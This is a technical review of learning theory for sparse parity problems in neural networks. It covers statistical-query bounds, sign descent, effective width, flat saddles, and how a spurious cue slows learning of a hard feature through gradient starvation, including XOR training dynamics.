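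A network of 1,000 neurons with the activation zᵏ had no plateau when trained on large batches, and its error declined steadily from the start. Depth can also create a signal that a single layer lacks. When the activation is z², a first-layer neuron trained separately has zero average gradient for any parity of more than two bits. But when Barak and colleagues trained all the layers of three-layer networks with this activation together, the networks learned parities of up to 4 bits out of 30 within 20,000 steps in all ten runs at each setting.

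### Larger inputs

The power law did not hold in a finer set of experiments. Barak and colleagues measured the median training time over 1,000 runs for each n from 10 to 40 and k from 2 to 8, and extended some settings to larger n. At a constant learning rate, the exponent increased as n grew, so extrapolating from small inputs would underestimate the training time for large ones.

Barak and colleagues suspect that the moving weights are responsible. The calculation of the gap assumes that the weights keep their initial values until the network has seen enough examples. In ordinary training the weights change after every batch, so later batches give estimates of a slightly different gradient. But movement can also enlarge the gap, as it did for the sinusoidal neuron, and Barak and colleagues did not test their explanation directly.

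Exact formulas exist only for the majority vote, which requires starting weights of equal size. For uniform and Gaussian weights, Barak and colleagues computed the gaps by enumerating all 2¹⁵ inputs of 15 bits. A reasonable share of random neurons had gaps comparable to majority's. These results concern small k. Shoshani and Shamir proved that for parities of very many bits, Gaussian weights make the coefficients exponentially small.

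### Buying data with width

A neuron that depends on fewer bits has a larger gap, and Edelman and colleagues used this to reduce the number of examples needed. Each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen bits and 0 on the rest, so it takes a majority vote of only those s bits. If those bits include the whole hidden set, the gap becomes visible after about s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1).

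In the running example with s = 15, about one neuron in 183 starts with all four hidden bits among its 15. Such a neuron's gradient entry for each hidden bit is about 0.008, so the signal is detectable after about 15,000 examples instead of 760,000. A network of several hundred neurons will probably contain a few of these "lottery tickets", and training amplifies them.

For even k, Edelman and colleagues proved that a width of about (n/s)ᵏ and a fixed dataset of about s^(k−1) × n² examples are enough, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on k and the target error. A larger s therefore allows a narrower network but requires more data. They add that truncating the gradients would remove the factor n².

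Neurons can also start with fewer bits than the hidden set contains. With s = 2 and k = 4, about one neuron in 213 starts with two of the four hidden bits, so training has to add only the other two. For this case, Edelman and colleagues proved that after one step some part of the network approximately computes the parity, but not that further training would isolate that part.

Their 200,000 training runs also varied the width, from 10 to 100,000 neurons. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps, and starting each neuron with weights on only two bits worked best. Extra width helped more here than in the online experiments of Barak and colleagues, where it stopped shortening the typical run. With a small fixed dataset, success depends mainly on whether any neuron can find the hidden bits, and more neurons make that more likely. In some of the narrower networks,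 however, a larger dataset lowered the success rate or slowed training.

### Matching the bound with sign descent

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, reduced the number of examples to about n^(k−1) without needing a wide network. They used sign descent, which replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1. Their version also sets entries with magnitude below a threshold to 0.

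The network has the activation zᵏ, starting weights of ±1 and a fixed second-layer weight of ±1 for each neuron. The derivative of zᵏ has degree k − 1, so it can't correlate with a parity of k + 1 bits, which makes the average gradient for an irrelevant bit exactly zero. For a relevant bit, the average gradient is k! times the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, up to sign.

At each step, weight decay shrinks all the weights. In half of the neurons, on average, the second-layer weight equals the product of the starting signs on the hidden bits. The gradient then exactly replaces what the relevant weights lose, while the irrelevant ones fade away. In the other neurons all the weights fade. The surviving neurons compute a multiple of the parity. For k = 2, the four possible sign patterns add up to

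2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

This takes about k log n steps, each with a new batch of about n^(k−1) examples. Each example contributes n gradient entries per neuron, so the total number of entries grows as n^k, which matches the lower bound on queries. The table compares the guarantees, omitting logarithms and factors that depend only on k and the target error.

| Guarantee | Width | Examples | Width × examples × n |
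|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | constant | n^(k+1) | n^(k+2) |
| Edelman and colleagues, s bits per neuron | (n/s)ᵏ | s^(k−1) × n² | n^(k+3)/s |
| Kou and colleagues | constant | n^(k−1) | nᵏ |
| Lower bound for queries | – | – | nᵏ |

The match concerns only growth with n, and the omitted factors can be enormous. In the running example, a direct calculation suggests that a relevant entry in one of these neurons stands out from the noise after about 50,000 examples. The theorem requires a batch of more than a trillion, even with its unspecified constant set to 1, mostly because of the logarithms.

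The method also differs from ordinary training. Its activation and threshold both depend on k, so the designer must know the degree in advance. It uses the correlation loss and huge batches, and it keeps the second layer fixed, although Kou and colleagues have a similar result in which that layer trains slowly. Taking signs also ties the method to the input coordinates, and they note that it could work less well if the data came in an unknown coordinate system. Sign descent resembles Adam under some settings, but the theorem doesn't show that a standard ReLU network reaches the bound.

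### Width, precision and time

Narrow networks need more precise gradients than wide ones. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives a single formula for this trade-off. The formula applies to a two-layer network that receives, for each first-layer weight, the correlation between the label and the neuron's derivative, with an error of up to τ. If every correlation the network receives is 0, the first-layer weights don't change.

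That last condition limits the number of different queries. As long as the errors can hide every correlation, the weights never change, so the network keeps repeating its initial queries. Each neuron supplies n queries, one per input. N candidate sets require about Nτ² queries, so the initial network needs roughly Nτ²/n neurons, which grows as n^(k−1) × τ².

Counting neurons overstates the number of distinct queries, because nearly identical neurons give nearly identical queries. Singh and colleagues therefore use an effective width, R, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all the neurons to a given accuracy. Any number of copies of the same neuron has an effective width of 1. Their general theorem gives a weaker bound of about n^(k−2) × τ² for parities. They recover the missing factor of n by ignoring the signs of the weights, which don't affect the size of any correlation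 with a parity.

They also constructed networks that match the sharper bound up to logarithmic factors. Each neuron responds to a pool of s bits, as in the sparse networks of Edelman and colleagues. If a pool contains all but one of the hidden bits, the gradient for the missing bit is large enough to reveal it. About (n/s)^(k−1) × log n pools are enough to include one like this for every bit of every possible hidden set.

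With M examples, τ is about 1/√M, which yields

M × R ≈ n^(k−1)

up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. For k = 4, a network with a constant effective width needs about n³ examples, while one with an effective width of n needs about n².

This step from tolerance to examples is an approximation, exact only while the weights stay fixed. The power law of Barak and colleagues may break down because it relies on the same assumption. Singh and colleagues conjecture that effective width without signs is the right measure for typical networks.

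The formula was tested on parities of 3 bits out of n = 5, 7, 9 and 11. For each run, the estimated effective width was summed over all training steps. When divided by n², as the formula suggests for k = 3, these totals were roughly the same for different n. This is weak evidence for the exponent, however, because n² grows only 4.8-fold between n = 5 and n = 11, not much more than the 3.3-fold growth of n^1.5. The estimation method can also overstate the effective width.

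In a second experiment, with 10 bits, the time to fit the training data fell roughly in inverse proportion to the network's effective width. The time to reach good accuracy on new inputs also fell at first, but rose beyond a certain width. Singh and colleagues suggest that the second layer fits the training examples so quickly that little residual is left to drive the search for the hidden bits. A fitted cue can weaken the Fourier gap in a similar way.

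### Flat saddles

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which long plateaus are not explained by training getting stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the loss worse. The model is a tree tensor network, which combines inputs step by step along a tree, with a small table of trainable numbers at each node. It can represent the parity of all its input bits by computing the parity of two values at every node.

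Researchers have proved that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum is a perfect solution, provided that the parameters are as small as possible for the function they compute. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this condition if it holds at the start. From any imperfect point, whether or not the condition holds, there is also a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the main theorem on local minima. These results hold even for parities, although the class of all parities is hard for gradient descent.

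What remains are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction eventually leads down. Furman and colleagues examined the point at which every number in every table is ½. The network then gives equal weight to both possible labels on every input, so it does no better than guessing. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times

r^(n/2 + 1)

At an ordinary saddle, the loss falls in proportion to r², the square of the distance moved, so a move of 0.1 lowers it by about 0.01 times a constant. For a parity of 32 bits, the corresponding factor is 10⁻¹⁷, so a direction that lowers the loss exists, but the slope is too small to identify it.

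The result concerns a parity of all the bits in a network whose tree already has a suitable structure. Furman and colleagues did not prove how long training takes to leave the saddle. For sparse parities, the loss of Barak and colleagues' block network is also flat near zero, though less so. Its correlation loss is minus the product of the k relevant weights, so if k = 4 and each of these weights is 0.1, the loss is only 0.0001 below its value at zero. Here the flatness depends on k, while n determines how much noise the relevant weights must overcome before the error starts to fall.

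## How a fitted cue weakens the gradient for the hard feature

A hidden parity gives a network a weak gradient from the first step. An easy cue in the same data does not weaken that gradient further at first. Once the network has learned the cue, however, it predicts most labels correctly, so little residual remains for learning the hidden bits. Under ideal conditions, the average gradient for the hard feature falls to 4ρ(1 − ρ) times its value without a cue, or 36 percent in the running example.

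### How the cue changes the data

Write f(x) for the hard feature and c(x) for the cue. In the data model of Qiu and colleagues, both are functions with values ±1 on separate bits, and each equals +1 on half of all inputs. Their sampling rule then gives a string x the probability

(1 + (2ρ − 1) f(x)c(x)) / 2ⁿ

At ρ = 0.9, a string on which the two functions agree is 1.8 times as likely as under uniform sampling, and a string on which they disagree is 0.2 times as likely. The hidden bits are still uniform on their own, and so are the cue bits.

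The part of the gradient that involves the label consists of averages of the label times some function b(x). Since the label is f(x), and f(x)² = 1, multiplying out gives

E[y·b(x)] = E₀[f(x)b(x)] + (2ρ − 1) E₀[c(x)b(x)]

where E₀ is the average over uniform inputs. The first term is what the hard feature would contribute without a cue. The cue adds a term of its own and takes nothing away.

### The first gradient

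Without a cue, the gradient entries of the ReLU neuron with 51 weights of 1 and an offset of 0 are half the coefficients of the majority function. Those coefficients are 0.112 for one bit, −0.0023 for three and 0.00015 for five. The cue adds ρ − ½ times another of these coefficients to every entry. Multiplying the cue by one of its own bits leaves a single bit, so the entry for a cue bit gains 0.4 × 0.112. Multiplying it by any other bit gives a parity of three bits, so every other entry changes by 0.4 × (−0.0023).

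| Type of bit | Number | Entry without the cue | Entry with the cue, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit | 4 | −0.00115 | −0.00206 |
| Cue bit | 2 | 0.00007 | 0.04498 |
| Irrelevant bit | 45 | 0.00007 | −0.00084 |

The Fourier gap between a cue bit and an irrelevant bit is now 0.0458, about 38 times the gap of 0.00122 between a hidden bit and an irrelevant bit. The gap for the hidden bits is the same with and without the cue, because the cue shifts the hidden and irrelevant entries by the same amount. Qiu and colleagues proved this for any two parities of even degree on separate bits, when n is odd. By the 1/g² rule, revealing the cue bits takes about 500 examples, while revealing the hidden bits takes about 670,000.

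Because of the common shift, picking the largest entries after the cue bits can fail to find the hidden bits. With random starting weights of ±1, the shift reduces the hidden bits' entries to a size of about 0.0002 in half of the neurons. Irrelevant bits have entries of size 0.001, so this method would select the wrong set in those neurons.

For a cue of degree j and a hard feature of degree k, the ratio of the gaps grows roughly as n^((k−j)/2). Here, doubling the input length roughly doubles the ratio. The cue's gap exceeds that of the hidden bits once ρ passes about 0.511, so the cue doesn't need to be very reliable to lead at the start.

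Qiu and colleagues used this lead to prove that a network can learn the cue first. They adapted the layer-by-layer proof of Barak and colleagues. After the first step, they also set every weight with a below-average gradient to zero, which leaves only the cue bits. Training then produces the best predictor that uses only these bits. The proof requires the cue to have a much lower degree than the hard feature.

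### The best output from the cue alone

A predictor that uses only the cue outputs v·c(x) for some number v. It is right on a share ρ of the examples and wrong on the rest, so its average logistic loss is

ρ log(1 + e^(−v)) + (1 − ρ) log(1 + e^v)

Raising v lowers the loss on majority examples and increases it on minority examples. The two effects balance at

v = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

which is about 2.2 at ρ = 0.9. The logistic loss treats this output as a confidence of 90 percent, exactly the share of examples on which the cue is right.

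The residual is now much smaller on majority examples than on minority ones. For the logistic loss, its size is one minus the probability the network gives the correct label, so it is 1 − ρ on majority examples and ρ on minority examples, or 0.1 and 0.9 here. In a batch of 32, the three or so minority examples together contribute about as much weight to the gradient as the other 29.

This balance holds exactly for the averages. Compared with uniform sampling, a majority string is 2ρ times as likely and has a residual of size 1 − ρ. A minority string is 2(1 − ρ) times as likely and has a residual of size ρ. The product is 2ρ(1 − ρ) in both cases, so every string counts equally again. Up to its sign, the gradient for any other part of the network is therefore

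2ρ(1 − ρ) × E₀[f(x) ∂ŷ/∂θ]

Without a cue, the initial residual is y/2, so the gradient is ½E₀[f(x) ∂ŷ/∂θ]. Dividing the gradient with the fitted cue by this gradient gives the factor 4ρ(1 − ρ), which Qiu and colleagues derived for the logistic loss.

The squared loss gives the same factor. Its best cue-only output has size v = 2ρ − 1, or 0.8, which is the correlation between the cue and the label. The residual then has size 2(1 − ρ) on majority examples and 2ρ on minority examples. Weighting these by their probabilities and adding them gives 4ρ(1 − ρ) for every string, compared with 1 when there is no cue.

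The factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) is also the variance of the label among examples with the same cue value. The label's mean among those examples is ±(2ρ − 1), so its variance is 1 − (2ρ − 1)² = 4ρ(1 − ρ). The gradient for the hard feature is thus proportional to the label variance that the cue does not explain.

Fitting the cue also removes the shift in the first gradient. In the neuron above, a hidden bit's entry becomes −0.00041 and an irrelevant bit's 0.00003. The ratio of their magnitudes returns to about 16, as in a dataset without a cue, but both entries are 64 percent smaller than in that dataset.

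The gradient for the hard feature weakens as the network fits the cue. For the squared loss with a cue output of v·c(x), the gradient is multiplied by the factor 1 − (2ρ − 1)v. When ρ = 0.9, this factor falls linearly from 1 to 0.36 as v rises from 0 to 0.8. The gradient weakens because the hard feature and the cue have correlation 2ρ − 1 in the training data, so the cue output already accounts for part of the hard feature.

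### What a weaker gradient costs

Qiu and colleagues give the factor 4ρ(1 − ρ), called s here, but do not work out how much harder it makes training. That can be worked out from s, and the answer depends on whether the errors in the gradient shrink along with the signal.

Sampling errors do shrink. They come from the variation of the gradient between examples, which depends on the average squared residual. For the squared loss with a fitted cue, this average is

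ρ × 4(1 − ρ)² + (1 − ρ) × 4ρ² = 4ρ(1 − ρ)

compared with 1 at the start. The variance of the noise therefore shrinks by the factor s, and its typical size by √s. The signal shrinks by s, so the ratio of signal to noise falls only by √s, and seeing the hidden bits takes 1/s times as many examples. The logistic loss gives the same result. In the running example, the 760,000 examples needed to detect a hidden bit's entry become about 2.1 million.

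Several of the theorems on gradient descent assume errors of a fixed size, either as a tolerance τ or as random noise added to every step. These errors don't shrink when the cue is fitted, but the signal is multiplied by s. Averaging away the noise then takes 1/s² times as many steps. In the tolerance case, τ must also be multiplied by s, and reaching that accuracy by sampling takes 1/s² times as many examples.

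| ρ | Factor s | Cost with sampling noise, 1/s | Cost with fixed precision, 1/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 | 640 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

When the cue is highly reliable, s is about four times the share of minority examples. Halving that share therefore roughly doubles the resources needed to learn the hard feature under sampling noise and quadruples them under fixed precision.

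Wrong labels are a useful comparison because they weaken the signal without changing the sampling noise. A fitted cue at ρ = 0.9 increases the number of examples needed as much as flipping 20 percent of the labels if the errors in the gradient come from sampling, and as much as flipping 32 percent if the errors have a fixed size.

Ordinary online training is closer to the sampling case. Most of its error comes from small batches, and floating-point rounding errors are roughly proportional to the numbers being rounded. The weights also drift at s times the speed for the same learning rate, so training takes 1/s times as long even when noise is negligible.

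### The number of queries stays the same

Although the cue shrinks the gradient, it does not make the class of parities harder to learn from statistical queries. Showing this requires a small change to the earlier argument, because that argument relied on a single input distribution and here the distribution depends on the target.

A reference distribution gets around this problem. Let the inputs be uniform, and let the label equal the cue with probability ρ and its opposite otherwise, regardless of all other bits. These data have the same cue, with the same reliability, but no hard feature. Now take any candidate set S of four bits and compare the training data in which χ_S is the hard feature with the reference. For each input x and label y, the ratio of the two probabilities is

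1 + y·χ_S(x)

The ratio is 2 if the label matches the candidate parity and 0 if it doesn't. The reliability ρ has cancelled out. The exact answer to a query g(x, y) therefore differs from its average under the reference by the reference average of

g(x, y) × y·χ_S(x)

Under the reference, the functions y·χ_S(x) for different sets S have correlation 0 with each other, because y² = 1 and the inputs are uniform. The proof for parities then works as before, with the reference average as the oracle's uninformative answer.

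The statistical-query dimension relative to this reference is still 249,900, the number of sets of four bits out of 51. At τ = 0.1, a learner needs at least 2,499 queries to guarantee an accuracy above 95 percent on the training distribution. Without a cue, the same lower bound applies to guaranteeing more than 55 percent. The cue raises the accuracy a learner can reach without finding the hidden bits from 50 to 90 percent, but it doesn't change how long the search for them takes. If the learner also knows that the hidden bits lie outside the cue, 211,876 candidates remain and the bound drops slightly, to 2,118 queries.

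The exponent in n also stays the same. The factor s depends only on ρ, so for a fixed reliability it multiplies the training time by a constant. If ρ approaches 1 as the input grows, the multiplier is no longer constant. For example, with a minority share of 1/n, s is about 4/n, and the sampling cost is multiplied by about n/4.

The query bound is consistent with the smaller gradient because it covers every possible learner, including those that never fit the cue. A bound for one particular network can reflect the smaller gradient. If the network has already fitted the cue, the gradient variance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined is multiplied by s², which reduces it to 13 percent of its value without a cue.

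### Which learners avoid the delay

The delay depends on which queries the training method uses. The simplest way to avoid it is to keep correlating candidates with the label instead of the residual. The cue doesn't change these correlations for any set of four bits, so exhaustive search needs the same number of queries, at the same tolerance, as it would without the cue.

In gradient training, the loss function determines how much signal for the hard feature survives once the cue is fitted. The calculation above works for any loss. One finds the output at which the majority and minority examples' gradients on the cue cancel, then compares the remaining signal for the hard feature with its initial value.

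| Loss | Best cue output at ρ = 0.9 | Factor for the hard feature | Value at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, −yŷ | no limit | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, e^(−yŷ) | 1.1 | 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)) | 0.6 |
| Logistic | 2.2 | 4ρ(1 − ρ) | 0.36 |
| Squared | 0.8 | 4ρ(1 − ρ) | 0.36 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − yŷ) | 1 | 2(1 − ρ) | 0.2 |

The correlation loss has no delay of this kind because its residual is always the label. The gradient for the hidden bits does not shrink, but the cue's output keeps growing and can far exceed the hard feature's output for a long time. The hinge loss, at the other extreme, has zero gradient on examples with a margin above 1, so most of the majority examples stop contributing once the network has fitted the cue.

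Reweighting the examples helps in a more limited way. If minority examples count nine times as much as majority ones, and the weights average 1, the weighted data are uniform and the gradient returns to its full size. This avoids the slower drift of the model's weights and the 1/s² penalty from fixed errors. But a few heavily weighted examples then strongly influence each batch, which raises the variance of the sampling noise by a factor of 1/s, so detecting the hidden bits still takes 2.8 times as many examples as without a cue.

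A learner must also know which examples to reweight. Several methods, including Just Train Twice, train a first network briefly and treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority. This works if the network learns the cue much earlier than the hard feature. Qiu and colleagues found that two such methods could pick out the minority examples when both features were parities. But when the cue was almost as complex as the hard feature, the overlap between the selected examples and the true minority never reached half of their union. Retraining with extra weight on the selected examples then did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

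Adam partly undoes a uniform shrinkage of the gradient because it divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. If sampling noise dominates this estimate, the estimate shrinks by a factor of √s, so the useful part of each step falls to 0.6 of its original size instead of 0.36. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Adam learned the hard feature better than stochastic gradient descent on Qiu and colleagues' bit-string data with staircase features. Their theoretical explanation is different, and uses a two-layer ReLU network trained on two classes of Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent settles on a straight boundary that uses one input, while sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, learns a bent boundary that uses two. Either mechanism could contribute to the bit-string result.

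### When the cue is only partly fitted

The value 4ρ(1 − ρ) assumes that the network fits the cue completely before it makes progress on the hard feature. This assumption is reasonable for the running example, where the ratio between the initial gaps is 38. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives some further support by proving that networks in the kernel regime learn a frequent, strong cue faster than the hard feature early in training. However, a network in this regime is so wide that its internal features barely change, so the theorem doesn't describe how a network finds hidden bits.

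The assumption fails for staircase functions. When Qiu and colleagues used thresholded staircases for both the cue and the hard feature, networks learned parts of both at the same time. So while the hard feature is growing, the factor is between 1 and 4ρ(1 − ρ). For the logistic loss at ρ = 0.9, when the cue's output has reached 1, a little under half of its final value, the factor is 0.63.

A network can also overshoot, raising the cue's output far above 2.2. The logistic loss then puts almost no weight on majority examples, and the factor drops from 0.36 towards 2(1 − ρ), or 0.2. The gradient on the cue reverses and pulls the output back down. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) reports that confident errors on minority examples are an important reason large learning rates make networks rely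 less on misleading cues. Its datasets include parities with 10 percent minority examples. Based on the average gradient alone, overconfidence should slow learning of the hard feature, so the reported benefit probably depends on something this calculation leaves out, such as large steps that disrupt what the network has learned about the cue.

### Shared bits and shared neurons

Qiu and colleagues place the cue and the hard feature on separate bits, and they note that real data may not separate them so cleanly. The factor still holds with some overlap, because its derivation only needs the two functions to have correlation 0 under uniform inputs, which is true of any two different parities. But the total delay can be very different, because learning a cue that shares bits with the hard feature gives the network a head start, which could outweigh a gradient 64 percent smaller.

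When the cue and the hard feature use separate bits, neurons that have learned the cue help little with the hard feature. Suppose the cue bits alone determine whether a neuron is on or off. The gradient for one hidden bit then contains the parity of the other three. The neuron's state doesn't depend on that parity, so the average is exactly zero. Qiu and colleagues conclude that these neurons use up part of the network's capacity, and that a small network might never learn the hard feature. In their experiments, neurons did separate into one group for the cue and another for the hard feature, but Qiu and colleagues did not prove that this must happen.

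A shared neuron would behave differently. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed an idealized neuron that responds to both a one-bit cue and a parity of two bits, with both of its layers training together. The cue's output again settles at log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The response to the hard feature then grows at the rate

2ρ(1 − ρ) × log(ρ/(1 − ρ))

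The logarithm appears because learning the cue also increases the neuron's second-layer weight, which amplifies the gradient for everything else in that neuron. Between ρ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.99, this rate falls about fivefold, while 4ρ(1 − ρ) falls sixteenfold. The calculation describes a single neuron and ignores how the growing hard feature changes the residual. In simulations of whole networks, LaBonte and Muthukumar also saw separate groups of neurons, which limits how much this amplification can help.

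### As the hard feature emerges

The factor also assumes that the neurons for the hard feature still have an output close to zero. As their output grows, it also shrinks the residual, with or without a cue. The cue's effect is then measured by comparing the hard feature's gradient in networks with and without a cue, at the same output u·f(x) for the hard feature. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for the ratio of these gradients, assuming that the cue's output stays at its best value for each u.

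The ratio is 4ρ(1 − ρ) at u = 0 and rises towards 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)) as u grows. For ρ = 0.9, it is 0.36 at u = 0 and 0.55 at u = 2, and it approaches 0.6. The cue therefore slows learning of the hard feature most at the beginning of the search, when the feature's gradient is already weakest.

As u increases, the cue's best output falls from log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) towards half that value, or from 2.2 towards 1.1 in the running example. Qiu and colleagues write that it would fall to zero if the network became infinitely confident in the hard feature, but minimizing their formula for the loss gives the higher limit. This strengthens their main point that networks keep a reliable cue after learning the hard feature. When the cue's reliability was about 0.6, however, they saw the network gradually forget it.

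### Gradient starvation

When one feature weakens the gradient for another, researchers often call the effect gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature prevents a network from learning a rarer one. In the paper's model, every example of one class contains feature A, a fraction of them also contain feature B, and the other class contains neither, so the presence of either feature identifies the first class.

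As the network becomes confident because of A, the residual shrinks on all examples, including those that contain B. Suppose B occurs in 10 percent of the class and training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 99.99 percent. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the network then gives an example with only B a probability of at most 72 percent.

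They also made all the dog pictures in a dataset brighter and all the cat pictures darker. A network trained on them classified similarly altered test pictures perfectly but was right on only 43.2 percent of the originals. Brightness was a cue with ρ = 1, so no training example contradicted it and 4ρ(1 − ρ) was zero. If even a small share of examples contradict the cue, some gradient for the hard feature always remains.

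Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the idea formally in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength under the logistic loss with weight decay. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters, as in the kernel regime.

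Pezeshki and colleagues measure something different from Qiu and colleagues. They compare the final responses of a network whose features are fixed, and a feature's strength reflects how strongly the network's initial derivatives pick it up. The factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) describes how fast a network can find new features during training, and it depends only on how often the cue is right. A network can therefore learn the hard feature perfectly after a long delay, a case that the formal definition of starvation doesn't capture.

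Pezeshki and colleagues also emphasize the logistic loss, because in a linearized network the squared loss lets each principal direction of the features develop independently. Here, however, both losses weaken the gradient for the hard feature by the same factor. The cue and the hard feature are correlated in the training data, so neither is a principal direction by itself, and fitting the cue under the squared loss moves the network along a mixture of the two.

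To counter starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but usually indicated the wrong label in testing. Test accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 percent. They chose the penalty's strength using the test data, so the result shows what the method can do under favourable conditions. The network still learned the colour, but with less confidence, and it also learned the digits' shapes.

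The calculation for a partly fitted cue suggests one way such a penalty could help with a hidden parity. At ρ = 0.9, holding the cue's output at 1 instead of 2.2 would leave 63 percent of the hard feature's gradient instead of 36 percent. But the gradient would still be that of a four-bit parity, and it would weaken just as quickly as n grows.

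## From first step to last: training on XOR with a one-bit cue

The factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) describes the gradient at one moment, when the network has fitted the cue but has not yet begun to learn the hard feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar followed training from the first step for a simpler pair, a two-bit hard feature and a one-bit cue. They trained both layers of a two-layer ReLU network jointly, using online training and the logistic loss.

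The label y = −x₁x₂ is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two bits, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are equal. This is the parity of the two bits with its sign reversed. The cue is the single bit x₃, and the other n − 3 bits are irrelevant. The formulas below use the minority share, m = 1 − ρ, which LaBonte and Muthukumar call λ.

### XOR without a cue

They started from a result about XOR alone. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proved that ordinary training in small steps learns XOR from about n examples, up to powers of log n, while kernel methods need about n². Earlier proofs that achieved a bound of about n examples had changed the network or the training method, for instance by training one layer at a time.

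Four neurons are enough to compute XOR:

y = ½[σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂)]

Each neuron responds to one of the four patterns of x₁ and x₂. A neuron with a positive second-layer weight a should therefore point along x₁ − x₂, in either direction, and one with a negative a along x₁ + x₂. The XOR weight, w_XOR, is the length of the component of a neuron's weight vector along the correct line. With random starting weights, it is typically about 1/√n of the vector's total length.

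To see how this part grows, take any input and flip both x₁ and x₂. The label stays the same, but the example now pushes the neuron's first two weights the opposite way. The two pushes cancel unless the flip also switches the neuron on or off. That happens only when the first two bits contribute more to the weighted sum than all the other bits together, which at the start is true of a share of inputs on the order of 1/√n. As the XOR weight grows, the share rises, so the growth is exponential:

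change in w_XOR per step ≈ η × w_XOR / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 η w_XOR

where η is the learning rate. It is convenient to measure training time as the number of steps multiplied by η. For n = 1,000, the XOR weight needs about nine units of time at this rate to grow from 1/√n of the neuron's length to a size comparable with the rest. In general, the time is proportional to log n.

Glasgow then shows that the neurons with a large XOR weight come to dominate the network, even if they are a minority. A larger first-layer weight makes the second-layer weight grow faster, and vice versa, so these neurons outgrow the others. The network also balances the four patterns, because the pattern it predicts worst has the largest residual, which makes the neurons for that pattern grow fastest.

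The theorem requires batches of more than n examples and inputs made of ±1 bits. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) explains that the argument fails for Gaussian inputs because some lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. LaBonte and Muthukumar build on Glasgow's analysis, and their results also hold only for ±1 bits.

### The cue gets ahead

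Adding the cue changes training almost immediately. The label times x₃ averages 1 − 2m, and a neuron with random weights is on for about half of the inputs, so the average gradient pushes the cue weight w_cue by a(½ − m). This push does not depend on rare inputs, as the push on the XOR weight does. Let θ be the length of a neuron's weight vector at the start; its second-layer weight a starts at +θ or −θ. Up to a constant factor,

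change in w_cue ≈ η(½ − m) × sign(a) × (|w_cue| + θ)

In about half the neurons, w_cue and a start with opposite signs, so the cue weight shrinks to zero and then grows with the same sign as a. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this Phase Ia. It lasts for a time of about √(log n / n). With n = 100, m = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a typical misaligned cue weight of θ/10 should change sign after about five steps.

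In Phase Ib, the cue weight grows exponentially. The XOR weight can grow exponentially too, but its limit is

change in w_XOR ≤ constant × η(w_XOR + θ(log n)^C / √n)

where C is a large constant. The term that doesn't depend on the current weight is θ for the cue but only about θ/√n for XOR, apart from logarithms. The cue therefore gets a large head start. After a time of about log log n, the cue weight exceeds all the other parts of the neuron combined, and the network's prediction equals x₃ on nearly every input.

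This result holds for any fixed m below ½, and it is relevant to methods such as Just Train Twice. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first, briefly trained network must train at least until the end of Phase I, because before then its errors may have little to do with the cue.

### The cue saturates

In Phase II, the network's output is no longer small, and the residual starts to matter. A neuron with a dominant cue weight is on when x₃ has the same sign as a. Training a ReLU neuron in small steps keeps |a| close to the length of its first-layer weights, which by now is nearly |w_cue|, so the neuron's output is about w_cue² in size.

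Let γ̄ be half the average of w_cue² over all neurons. The margin, which is the label times the output, is then close to +γ̄ on nearly every majority example and −γ̄ on nearly every minority example. The cue weight changes by

change in w_cue ≈ η w_cue × (1 − m − ψ(γ̄))

where ψ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The cue weight would stop growing at γ̄ = log((1 − m)/m), the best output from the cue alone, where ψ(γ̄) equals the cue reliability, 1 − m.

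For the XOR weight, the proof gives an upper limit:

change in w_XOR ≤ constant × η(e^(−cγ̄) × M + θ / (√n log n))

Here c is a constant below 1, and M is the largest value of w_cue² × w_XOR over all neurons. The factor e^(−cγ̄) reflects the shrinking residual on majority examples. The cue also holds back the XOR weight because x₃ alone now determines whether a neuron is on or off. Flipping both XOR bits therefore almost never changes the neuron's state, and the pushes on the XOR weight cancel almost completely.

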